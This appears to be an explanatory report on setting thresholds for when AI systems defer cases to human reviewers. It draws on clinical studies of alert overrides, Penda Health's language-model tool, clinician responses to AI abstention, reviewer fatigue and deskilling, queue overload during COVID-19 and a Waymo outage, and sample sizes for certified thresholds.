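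More pressure on doctors does not seem to be enough. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* (2024), a systematic review, describes another randomised trial of the CT Head Rule, which combined reminders with audits and feedback to doctors. The scanning rate fell from 41.5% to 39.8% in the intervention group and barely changed in the control group. The fall could be due to chance. In a third study, scanning fell from 83.4% to 73.4% after teaching sessions and reminders. This larger fall fits the idea that promotion works better where there is more unnecessary scanning to remove, but the study had no control group.

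An organisation therefore can't assume that staff who follow one threshold will follow the next, even if it introduces both the same way.

### Overridden alerts for pulmonary embolism

Clinicians often dismiss the rule-based advice that software shows them automatically. *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In another study it cites, a clinician received 56 alerts a day on average and spent 49 minutes dealing with them. At that volume, clinicians may dismiss good alerts along with bad ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

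To learn whether the overrides were mistakes, researchers have to find out what happened to the patients. A team at one American teaching hospital did this for CT scans that look for a pulmonary embolism. Whenever an emergency doctor ordered such a scan, software calculated the patient's Wells score. If the score was 4 or less, an alert suggested doing a D-dimer blood test first, because a normal result makes an embolism highly unlikely in patients with a low score.

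The researchers counted a scan as an override if the patient had a low score and either a normal D-dimer result or no D-dimer test. Between January 2011 and August 2013, 589 of 2,993 scans were overrides, or about one in five.

| | Scans | Embolisms found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
| Override, no D-dimer test | 563 | 25 | 4.4% |
| Override, normal D-dimer | 26 | 0 | 0% |

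Doctors found an embolism in 4.2% of the scans they ordered by overriding the alert. After the researchers adjusted for risk factors, the odds of finding one were still about half as high when doctors overrode the alert as when they did not.

This does not prove that the overrides were mistakes. If the score works at all, doctors should find fewer embolisms when they order scans against its advice, because those patients are at lower risk. The researchers got a similar result among patients with low scores alone, but the groups in that comparison also differed in risk. The low-score patients whose doctors followed the advice had all had an abnormal D-dimer before their scan, and embolisms are more likely in patients with that result.

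The 25 embolisms also don't show that the advice was unsafe. The alert recommended a D-dimer blood test, and most of these patients would probably have had an abnormal result and then a scan. The likely harm from the overrides was the many scans that a blood test could have avoided. Only the results from the 26 patients with a normal D-dimer help show whether following the advice would have missed embolisms. None of them had one, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 11%.

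At other hospitals, researchers had trouble counting the overrides. *Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* found that 34.6% of scanned patients had not had a D-dimer test. The researchers could not tell whether doctors had judged these patients high-risk, in which case the test was unnecessary, or had bypassed the rule.

*The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* found that a third of scans at another hospital did not follow the rules, but the apparent override rate depended heavily on how the researchers filled in one subjective item. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis, and that opinion is hard to recover from old records. When the researchers gave every patient those three points, 18.7% lacked a recommended D-dimer test.

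### Overrides with a good reason

Some doctors who override a score have noticed a danger that it leaves out. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* reviewed 1,566 patients who had been scanned for embolism. The PERC rule would have spared 145 of them the scan, but 9 of those 145 had an embolism, so a doctor who overrode the rule to scan those nine would have been right. But the doctors' instincts were not better overall. Scans ordered on a hunch found an embolism in 15% of patients, compared with 18% of those PERC would have sent for further testing.

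The Wells score omits some risk factors, such as obesity. *Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* describes three patients with obesity and several other illnesses who had an embolism, and the Wells score identified none of them. The score may also be biased against such patients, because their other illnesses could plausibly explain their symptoms, so they may not receive the three points for a likely embolism. A doctor who knows this has a sound reason to order a scan despite a low score.

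Three cases show that such overrides can be right, but they were described because the patients had embolisms, so they can't show how often such overrides are right. To find out, researchers would have to record the doctor's reason at the time of each override and compare the results for different reasons.

### Warnings from a language model in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool based on a language model, to its electronic records.

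In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saves time, but then the tool never checks the cases in which a clinician is confident and wrong.

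*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the first version of the system for advice. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The clinicians' original notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and they fully or partly removed it in 118 of those (22%). The system gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of them (58%).

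Inertia is a more likely explanation for much of the gap than clinicians spotting bad advice and choosing it. When the researchers re-examined the advice rated most dangerous, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice in those cases, and as having ignored good advice after a useful warning.

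Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It checks the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then carry on without changing anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the tool's warnings with colleagues for whom it ran silently. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check still found a serious problem, so the warnings were making little difference. Without the silent group, Penda could have credited the warnings with fixes that clinicians would have made anyway.

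Clinicians might have missed the warnings, left them unread, or read and rejected them. Penda's staff watched clinicians and found that the software was often so slow that its advice came late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

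Red signals were a better guide to treatment errors than to errors in choosing tests. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29% after a red signal and 31% after a green one, so a red signal barely indicated whether the clinician had made a mistake. A single override rate for both types of warning would mix justified dismissals with dangerous ones. OpenAI, which supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

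### What the 2026 trial found for patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial to test whether the second version helped patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

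Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

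A panel of six Kenyan physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged whether the clinician's response to the advice was justified. The table shows the panel's verdicts, which Agweyu and colleagues published as a flow chart.

| Clinician's response | Warnings | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
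| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Ignored | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The override rate is 23% if it counts only the warnings that clinicians ignored, and 80% if it also counts those they followed in part. Most of the responses that the panel considered unjustified were to warnings followed in part. A record of only whether the clinician accepted or dismissed each warning would not have shown these cases.

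The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members worked from written records, so they could not see good reasons that clinicians had but did not write down. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being worth acting on. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

Still, the panel's verdicts suggest that clinicians passed up many chances to improve care. This may have reduced any benefit to patients, but the trial did not test what would have happened if clinicians had followed every warning, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The tool also used GPT-4o, a much older model than those available in late 2026.

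### When an override is information and when it is noise

An override is useful evidence about a threshold if the person has information that the score doesn't reflect. In the worked example, the system clears 4,760 cases, 10 of which are misses. Suppose staff call back 238 of the cleared cases, or 5%, for review.

| How staff choose cases | Called back | Misses found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 238 | 0.5 on average | 0.21% |
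| Using knowledge the score lacks | 238 | 5 | 2.1% |

The override rate is the same in both rows. In the first, the yield equals the miss rate among all cleared cases, so staff do no better than if they chose cases at random. In the second, they find misses at ten times that rate. If a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, the cost rule requires a yield of at least 1%, which only the overrides in the second row reach.

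The yield should be compared with that limit, or with the miss rate among similar cases that nobody called back. It should not be compared with the yield among cases the system deferred, because that yield will be higher whenever the score works. The embolism study's result is hard to interpret because the study compared override scans with scans that followed the advice.

When staff overrides catch real misses, the cause can be a wrong cut-off or a feature missing from the model. If the misses have scores just below the cut-off, lowering it would catch more of them. If they have very low scores but share a feature such as obesity, a cut-off low enough to catch them would also defer many harmless cases. It is then better to add the feature to the model or use a separate rule to send patients who have it to a human.

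Staff can also dismiss cases that the system has deferred, as Penda's clinicians did when they ignored a red warning. If almost none of the dismissed cases turn out to be serious, that suggests the cut-off is too cautious. In the worked example, where one miss counts as much as 100 reviews, "almost none" means fewer than 1 in 100.

By this standard, the 141 overrides in the CT Head trial look like noise, because the rule flagged all 88 important injuries and so none of the 141 patients had one. But zero out of 141 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, which many doctors would consider high enough to justify a scan. For doctors who wanted to record trivial injuries, the overrides reflected a disagreement about what counts as serious, and changing the cut-off would not settle that.

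Override rates can be low even when a threshold is bad. A doctor who wrongly ticks "dangerous accident" on the CT Head checklist gets the scan without recording an override. Staff may also have stopped questioning the advice. By the end of Penda's 2025 study, the 10% of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red left none. The panel in the later trial rated about 4% of the advice behind red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians who always complied may have accepted some bad advice.

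Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. Penda's rate fell by about half after the company improved the software and coached its staff, neither of which had anything to do with whether the warnings were right. Where no human sees the cases the AI clears, its misses could increase without any rise in overrides.

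## What happens to the cases that humans receive

Deferring a case helps only if the person who receives it gets it right. In the worked example, the system defers 490 serious cases and misses 10. If reviewers recognise 90% of the serious cases they open, they miss another 49. The AI's sensitivity is 98%, but the AI and the reviewers together catch only 441 of the 500 serious cases, or 88%.

Under the cost rule for a fallible reviewer, the correct threshold falls by one percentage point for each point of accuracy that reviewers lose. Suppose an error costs as much as 4 reviews, and an operator set the threshold at 0.65 when reviewers were right 90% of the time. If their accuracy has since fallen to 80%, the correct threshold is 0.55. If the operator hasn't updated the threshold, a case that the AI is 60% likely to get right still goes to a person, at an expected cost of 1.8 reviews, when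 letting the AI act would cost 1.6.

### How clinicians respond when the AI abstains

Researchers often estimate how well a deferral system will work by combining the model's past answers with decisions that people made without any AI. This assumes that people judge a case the same way whether they know the AI has declined it or have no AI at all. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states.

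The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to the failure, and then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three. An AI model had scored each condition for each patient, and 75% of its 135 predictions were right.

In the experiment, Jabbour and colleagues picked 28 predictions by hand, rather than with a real deferral threshold, and treated them as the ones a good threshold would withhold. The model's accuracy averaged 10% on these predictions and 91% on the other 107.

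Each clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, clinicians were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first group, of 125, saw every prediction. The second group, of 134, saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions. Before starting, the second group had to confirm they understood that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

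The table covers only the 28 conditions with bad predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
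| Correct treatment decisions | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |

Bad AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, a statistically significant drop, and withholding them brought accuracy back to within 2 points of the baseline. But when the AI abstained, clinicians made different mistakes than they did with no AI. They missed 18% more diagnoses (46% instead of 39%) and 35% more treatments.

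The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses was not. The intervals for 39% and 46% overlap for more than half their length, so the data are compatible with no increase or with one much larger than 18%. The result for overall accuracy is no more precise, so although the study found no significant difference between 66% and 64%, clinicians could still be several points less accurate after an abstention.

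Participants also always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice during the 20-minute survey may explain part of any difference from the baseline. The comparison between the two AI groups is sounder because it was randomised.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, despite the check on their understanding. The conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, and may have reasoned about them differently. In risk-based triage, a deferral means that the case might be serious, so reviewers who read meaning into it could overdiagnose instead. The study did not test this kind of triage.

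Clinicians working without AI were 80% accurate on the conditions that the model predicted well, but only 66% accurate on the ones it predicted badly. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so an operator who measures reviewers' accuracy on all cases will probably overestimate their accuracy on the deferred ones.

### When the queue grows

Reviewers' accuracy can also fall because the system sends them too many cases. When a shift in the cases raises the deferral rate, the same staff have more to review. They can spend the usual time on each case and let the queue lengthen, or hurry and make more mistakes.

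Delays grow much faster than the workload when a team is already busy. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and the team works through them one at a time. A case then takes on average

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

from arrival to decision. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the worked example arrive over a month, and the reviewers, who work around the clock, can handle 5,500. With 5,240 deferrals, the average case takes 1/260 of a month, or just under 3 hours. If deferrals rise by only 4%, to 5,450, it takes 1/50 of a month, or more than 14 hours. If prevalence rises to 15%, deferrals reach 5,720, which is more than the team can handle, and the backlog grows by 220 cases a month.

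If the reviewers hurry instead, they have to work 4% faster to keep up with the 5,720 cases. Of these, 1,470 are serious, so each percentage point of sensitivity that the reviewers lose means about 15 more missed cases, half as many as the AI misses in total.

A surge of this kind occurred in the early months of COVID-19. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before to 1,363 three weeks after, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

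Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy or how staff responded, so their study does not show how the surge affected care. They report that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. An overloaded hospital may therefore turn a system off even when more of its patients are seriously ill.

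During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis waited so long for an answer from a remote worker that they added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a worker to confirm the decision. The power cut put out lights across the city, and a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog. The company said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

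SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a harsher account after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 of the taxis had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, and the company has not published the number of requests, so it is impossible to tell how far the spike exceeded capacity.

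A threshold that produces a manageable number of requests on an average day can produce too many when many cars request help at the same moment for the same reason. Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that clearing gridlock may require moving certain cars before others, which is hard for a remote service that handles each car separately.

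Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue and may improve the cars' decisions, but it also means fewer human checks during the kind of unusual event for which the company introduced them.

### Which reviews are worth the reviewer's time

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that a review is useful only if it can change what happens to the case. They therefore argue that a team that cannot review every case should not choose cases by how much its reviewers know that the model doesn't.

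Let b be the model's estimate of the probabilities for a case and a the best action given b. After a human gives an opinion h, the estimate becomes b_h. If V(b_h) is the expected reward of the best action under the new estimate, and R(a, b_h) is the expected reward of sticking with a, then

value of the review = average over possible opinions of [V(b_h) − R(a, b_h)].

The term in brackets is zero unless the opinion makes some other action better than a. Suppose doctors treat a condition when its probability is above 5/6, and the model puts it at 30%. A radiologist's opinion that raises the estimate to 60% is very informative, but the patient still gets no treatment. If the cut-off were 1/2, the same opinion would change the decision.

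Shah and colleagues tested this on real readings of 500 chest X-rays by five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions, and analysed the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition separately. With the cut-off at 1/2, the radiologist's opinion tended to add more value on the X-rays where it added more information, in all 25 pairings. With the cut-off at 5/6, its estimated value was zero for every X-ray in 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the X-rays on which radiologist and model disagreed most, a review added no value in 97% of cases on average.

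When many cases lay near the cut-off, choosing reviews by their estimated value worked better than choosing the cases where the model was least certain. When few cases lay near it, this method was no better than the much simpler one of choosing the cases closest to the cut-off. The figures also depend on a statistical model of how each opinion should change the probabilities, and on treating the majority view of the other four radiologists as correct.

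Another reason the right threshold depends on the reviewer's condition is that a less reliable opinion should change the estimate less. A tired reviewer is therefore worth consulting on a narrower band of cases around the cut-off.

### Deferral rules that follow a changing human

The basic version of learning to defer assumes that human accuracy stays the same over time, but accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Three methods published in 2026 are designed to allow for such changes.

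#### Using the reviewer's recent results

The method of Mou and colleagues takes in the case itself and whether the human was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, combines them. The ideal rule is to defer case x at time t when

P_t(human is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x).

The only change from the fixed-human rule is the subscript t, which lets the human's accuracy vary with time.

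On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the method raised the combined accuracy of the human and AI by between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points over a standard system. The humans were simulated, but their accuracy followed that of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest could be due to chance. The method also produced gains on chest X-rays, but for that test the researchers had exaggerated a fatigue pattern from a study of radiology trainees to make differences between methods visible.

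Most of the gain on the photographs came from learning in advance when each annotator tended to get worse. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the human departed from the usual pattern, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points in the tests of a temporary drop. The system also learns about the human only from deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that reviewer has recovered.

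#### Counting the reviewer's workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use the case and the number of cases, n, that the human has already handled in the session. They assume that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

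where m is the point of steepest decline and k sets how sharp it is. With a peak of 100%, a low of 70%, k = 0.1 and m = 38, accuracy is 85% after 38 cases and about 70% after 80.

Each deferral leaves the human more tired for the next case, so the system cannot judge each case separately. It learns a policy by trial and error in simulated sessions. The policy gets the most answers right over the whole session while keeping the number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit, and in effect it keeps the human fresh for the cases that need them.

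Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Their method beat the best of four other methods by 3.0 points on one set of photographs and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other sets of images. The advantage depended on how fast people tired. When the method was trained on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on, the advantage was 5 points for a human whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, but only 0.8 points for one who stayed accurate.

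All of these humans were simulated. Every case tired them equally, and they made errors at random, whereas real people make more errors on hard images. One test simulated answers using a real fatigue curve from a 1997 study, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. That decline is far milder than the one that produced the 5-point gain.

#### Learning while the staff change

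*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* deals with a pool of experts whose skill changes and who are not always available. The system receives each case with a list of the available experts. It scores every possible answer and every available expert, and usually takes the option with the highest score. Occasionally it picks an option at random to learn about choices it would otherwise neglect. The only feedback is whether the chosen option was right, and the system updates its scores after each case.

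The main result is a guarantee that, under certain assumptions, the system's total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The upper limit on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so reducing that limit to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases. A hospital with a few thousand cases a year would wait a long time for much benefit from the guarantee.

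In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was perfect on two topics and guessed on the others, and their specialities gradually changed. The system mostly chose experts who were accurate at the time. In another test, which used photographs with real human labels, the system did better than a method based on the model's confidence.

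The random choices would be hard to accept in medicine. In the news experiment, the system chose at random half the time for the first 400 cases and still did so about 10% of the time at case 10,000. Some of those random choices were arbitrary answers given without a human involved. A safer version would experiment only by sending extra cases to people, but the published guarantee does not cover that version.

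None of the three methods has been tried on reviewers at work, so their gains are evidence that assuming human performance stays fixed can hurt performance, but not estimates of what a hospital would gain. The methods also need either prompt information about whether reviewers were right or a good model of how reviewers tire. They give the AI more cases just as human checking weakens, which is dangerous if the AI is getting worse too. Breaks may be a simpler remedy, since performance partly recovered after a midday break in the study of radiology trainees that Mou and colleagues used.

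### Loss of skill

Fatigue passes overnight, but people who rely on AI for months may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

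Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

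If the patients before and after were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors' sensitivity fell by about 21%. With the same proportional fall, reviewers in the worked example would recognise 71% of the serious cases they opened instead of 90%, and would miss about 142 instead of 49.

But the study had no control group, and critics have proposed other causes. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. A heavier workload could have lowered detection without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. The association remained after adjustment for other recorded factors, but this can't rule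 out unrecorded causes.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, points the opposite way, calling the study's findings a reassuring signal that doctors who use the software keep learning. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective trial, reports that evidence on both learning and loss of skill is scarce. The Polish result therefore justifies measuring reviewers' unaided performance, but not building its figure into a threshold.

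Colonoscopy software is also an imperfect comparison, because the doctor still examines every patient, while reviewers in a deferral system never see the cleared cases. Reviewers might lose their sense of what a harmless case looks like, or they might improve because a larger share of their cases would be serious (one in eleven instead of one in twenty in the worked example). The colonoscopy studies can't show which effect would be larger.

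## Setting a threshold that allows for change

Patients, equipment, models and reviewers all change, so a threshold that only just met its target on past data will probably fall short at some point after deployment. An operator can prepare for this by setting the threshold on local cases, leaving a margin for chance variation, and sending human reviewers every kind of case that the data do not cover. Statistical methods that attach a formal guarantee to a threshold handle chance variation well, but tests published in 2026 show that they protect much less against change.

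### Collecting local cases and choosing a target

The operator first runs the model on cases from the site where it will be used and establishes the correct answer for every case, including those with low scores. The developers of the PERC rule advised hospitals to do this through a pilot in which doctors kept testing everyone. If the operator knows the outcomes only for cases that staff chose to investigate, some misses go undetected and sensitivity is overestimated. The sample should consist of consecutive or randomly chosen cases, scored at the same point in the process as in real use. The operator should also record the machine, software and model version for each case, since each may need its own cut-off.

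Serious cases are usually scarce. Sensitivity depends only on them, so an operator can add more from the archives, although archived cases may come from older equipment. A sample enriched this way doesn't give the miss rate directly.

The operator then chooses a target, either a minimum sensitivity or a maximum miss rate. In the worked example, with 5% prevalence and 50% specificity, a sensitivity of 95% gives a miss rate of 0.52%, so a 95% sensitivity target and a 0.5% miss rate target are nearly equivalent. They diverge when prevalence changes. At 15% prevalence, the same sensitivity gives a miss rate of 1.7%, and keeping the miss rate at 0.5% would require a sensitivity of 98.6%, even if specificity stayed at 50%. An operator who expects prevalence to vary should therefore calculate the target for the highest plausible prevalence.

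### How many cases it takes

A system that misses nothing in a small sample may still miss many cases later. If its true sensitivity were 95%, the chance of seeing n serious cases without a miss would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 serious cases with no miss show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is at least 95%. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, give the general formula for a sample with no errors:

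n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ ln(1/(1 − α)),

where α is the highest error rate the operator will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about it. Here both are 0.05.

At 5% prevalence, an operator needs an average of about 1,180 cases to collect 59 serious ones, and about 1,440 to be 95% sure of collecting that many.

The same formula applies to the miss rate. To show that it is at most 0.5%, an operator needs 598 cleared cases with no miss. With 47.6% of cases cleared, that takes about 1,260 incoming cases, close to the figure for sensitivity. In both calculations, a system exactly at the limit would produce about three misses in the sample, so finding none is good evidence that the system is within the limit. After n cases with no miss, the upper limit is therefore about 3/n.

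These are minimum sizes, and a good system can easily fail such a test. The table shows how many serious cases an operator needs if the test allows some misses, and how often a system with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass.

| Misses allowed | Serious cases needed | All cases, at 5% prevalence | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 55% |
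| 6 | 234 | 4,680 | 81% |

With only 59 serious cases, the system in the worked example would fail 70% of the time, even though it comfortably meets the standard. The operator has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance. Adding cases after a failure until the system passes would raise the chance of approving a bad system.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the availability of a guarantee as the chance of proving that a system meets its target, and shows how this chance depends on the gap between true performance and the target. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases. If the true rate is 5%, an operator needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of proving that the system meets the target. Proving it separately for each of fifty groups takes 450 cases per group. If the true rate is 9%, that number rises to 13,407. A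 system that barely meets its target is therefore almost impossible to approve on local data.

### Setting the cut-off from a confidence bound

Suppose a hospital has a sample of 100 serious cases and wants a sensitivity of at least 95%. If it sets the cut-off at the sixth-lowest score, the system defers 95 of the sample cases, but there is about a 62% chance that the true sensitivity is below 95%. If it uses the second-lowest score instead, the system misses one case in the sample, and that chance drops to about 4%.

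Zhou and Wang simulated the obvious method, which is to choose a threshold from the observed error rate. With 200 calibration cases (the cases used to set the threshold) and a 5% limit on errors, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Thresholds set from an exact confidence bound did not exceed the limit in any trial.

Limiting the miss rate is also difficult because an operator usually tries many cut-offs and keeps the most lenient one that passes. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The operator can divide the accepted risk of error among the attempts. With 50 candidate cut-offs, each must then pass at 99.9% confidence, which requires 1,379 cleared cases without a miss instead of 598. Alternatively, the operator can fix the order in advance, start with the strictest cut-off, and stop at the first failure. This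 avoids dividing the risk, but one unlucky result can end the search early. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest cut-off failed, so the system answered nothing, although more lenient cut-offs would have passed.

The cases used to test the cut-off must also be separate from those used to train the model. Yu and Liu divide the data into three parts: one to train the model, one to choose the candidate cut-offs, and one that the operator uses only once, for the final test. If no candidate meets all the limits, their procedure reports that the task is infeasible. The random error that Rabanser and Papernot attribute to estimating a threshold from a finite sample shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

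### Cases that always go to a person

A cut-off is justified only for the kinds of case in the local sample. The operator should therefore list the kinds that are out of scope and defer all of them, using a check that runs before the cut-off is applied. The list might include images from a machine the sample did not cover, records with important values missing, and patient groups with too few serious cases to test.

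This step is needed because a model cannot be relied on to be unsure about unfamiliar cases. Saeed and colleagues tested something similar with language models that choose from a list of options. They removed the correct option from some questions, so that every answer was wrong. Even with a certified threshold, their system declined to answer only about 40% of these questions. When they moved the smaller model to banking queries with 77 possible categories, or to financial news with 20, between 30% and 60% of even its most confident 5% of answers were wrong, so no cut-off on its confidence score could have made it safe to use there.

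Excluding a group can also be an efficient use of reviewers' time. In the earlier example, the system had a sensitivity of only 90% for a group that made up 10% of cases, and it cleared 480 of the group's cases, including 5 misses. Deferring the whole group adds 480 reviews and gives reviewers the chance to catch all five misses, at a rate of 96 extra reviews per miss.

### Certified thresholds and the assumption they share

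Several methods turn this kind of calculation into a formal guarantee. One of the first for neural networks was Selection with Guaranteed Risk, which Yu and Liu trace to Geifman and El-Yaniv. It chooses a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the selective risk (in triage, the miss rate) below a limit.

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee, which holds on average. For an error that either happens or does not, the operator picks the most lenient cut-off for which

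(errors in the calibration sample + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

To aim for 95% sensitivity, the operator applies this method to serious cases only and counts each miss as an error. With no misses, 19 serious cases are enough, compared with 59 for the earlier method. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the average across hospitals. If many hospitals each set a cut-off from 19 serious cases, their average sensitivity would be at least 95%, but about 38% of them would be below 95%. A hospital concerned with its own patients should usually prefer the earlier method's stronger guarantee.

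Developers have begun to build such limits into medical AI. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that lets a medical model decide some patients' cases while limiting the share of those decisions that are wrong. In brain cancer, it let the model make some diagnoses from ordinary tissue slides, which reduced the need for molecular tests.

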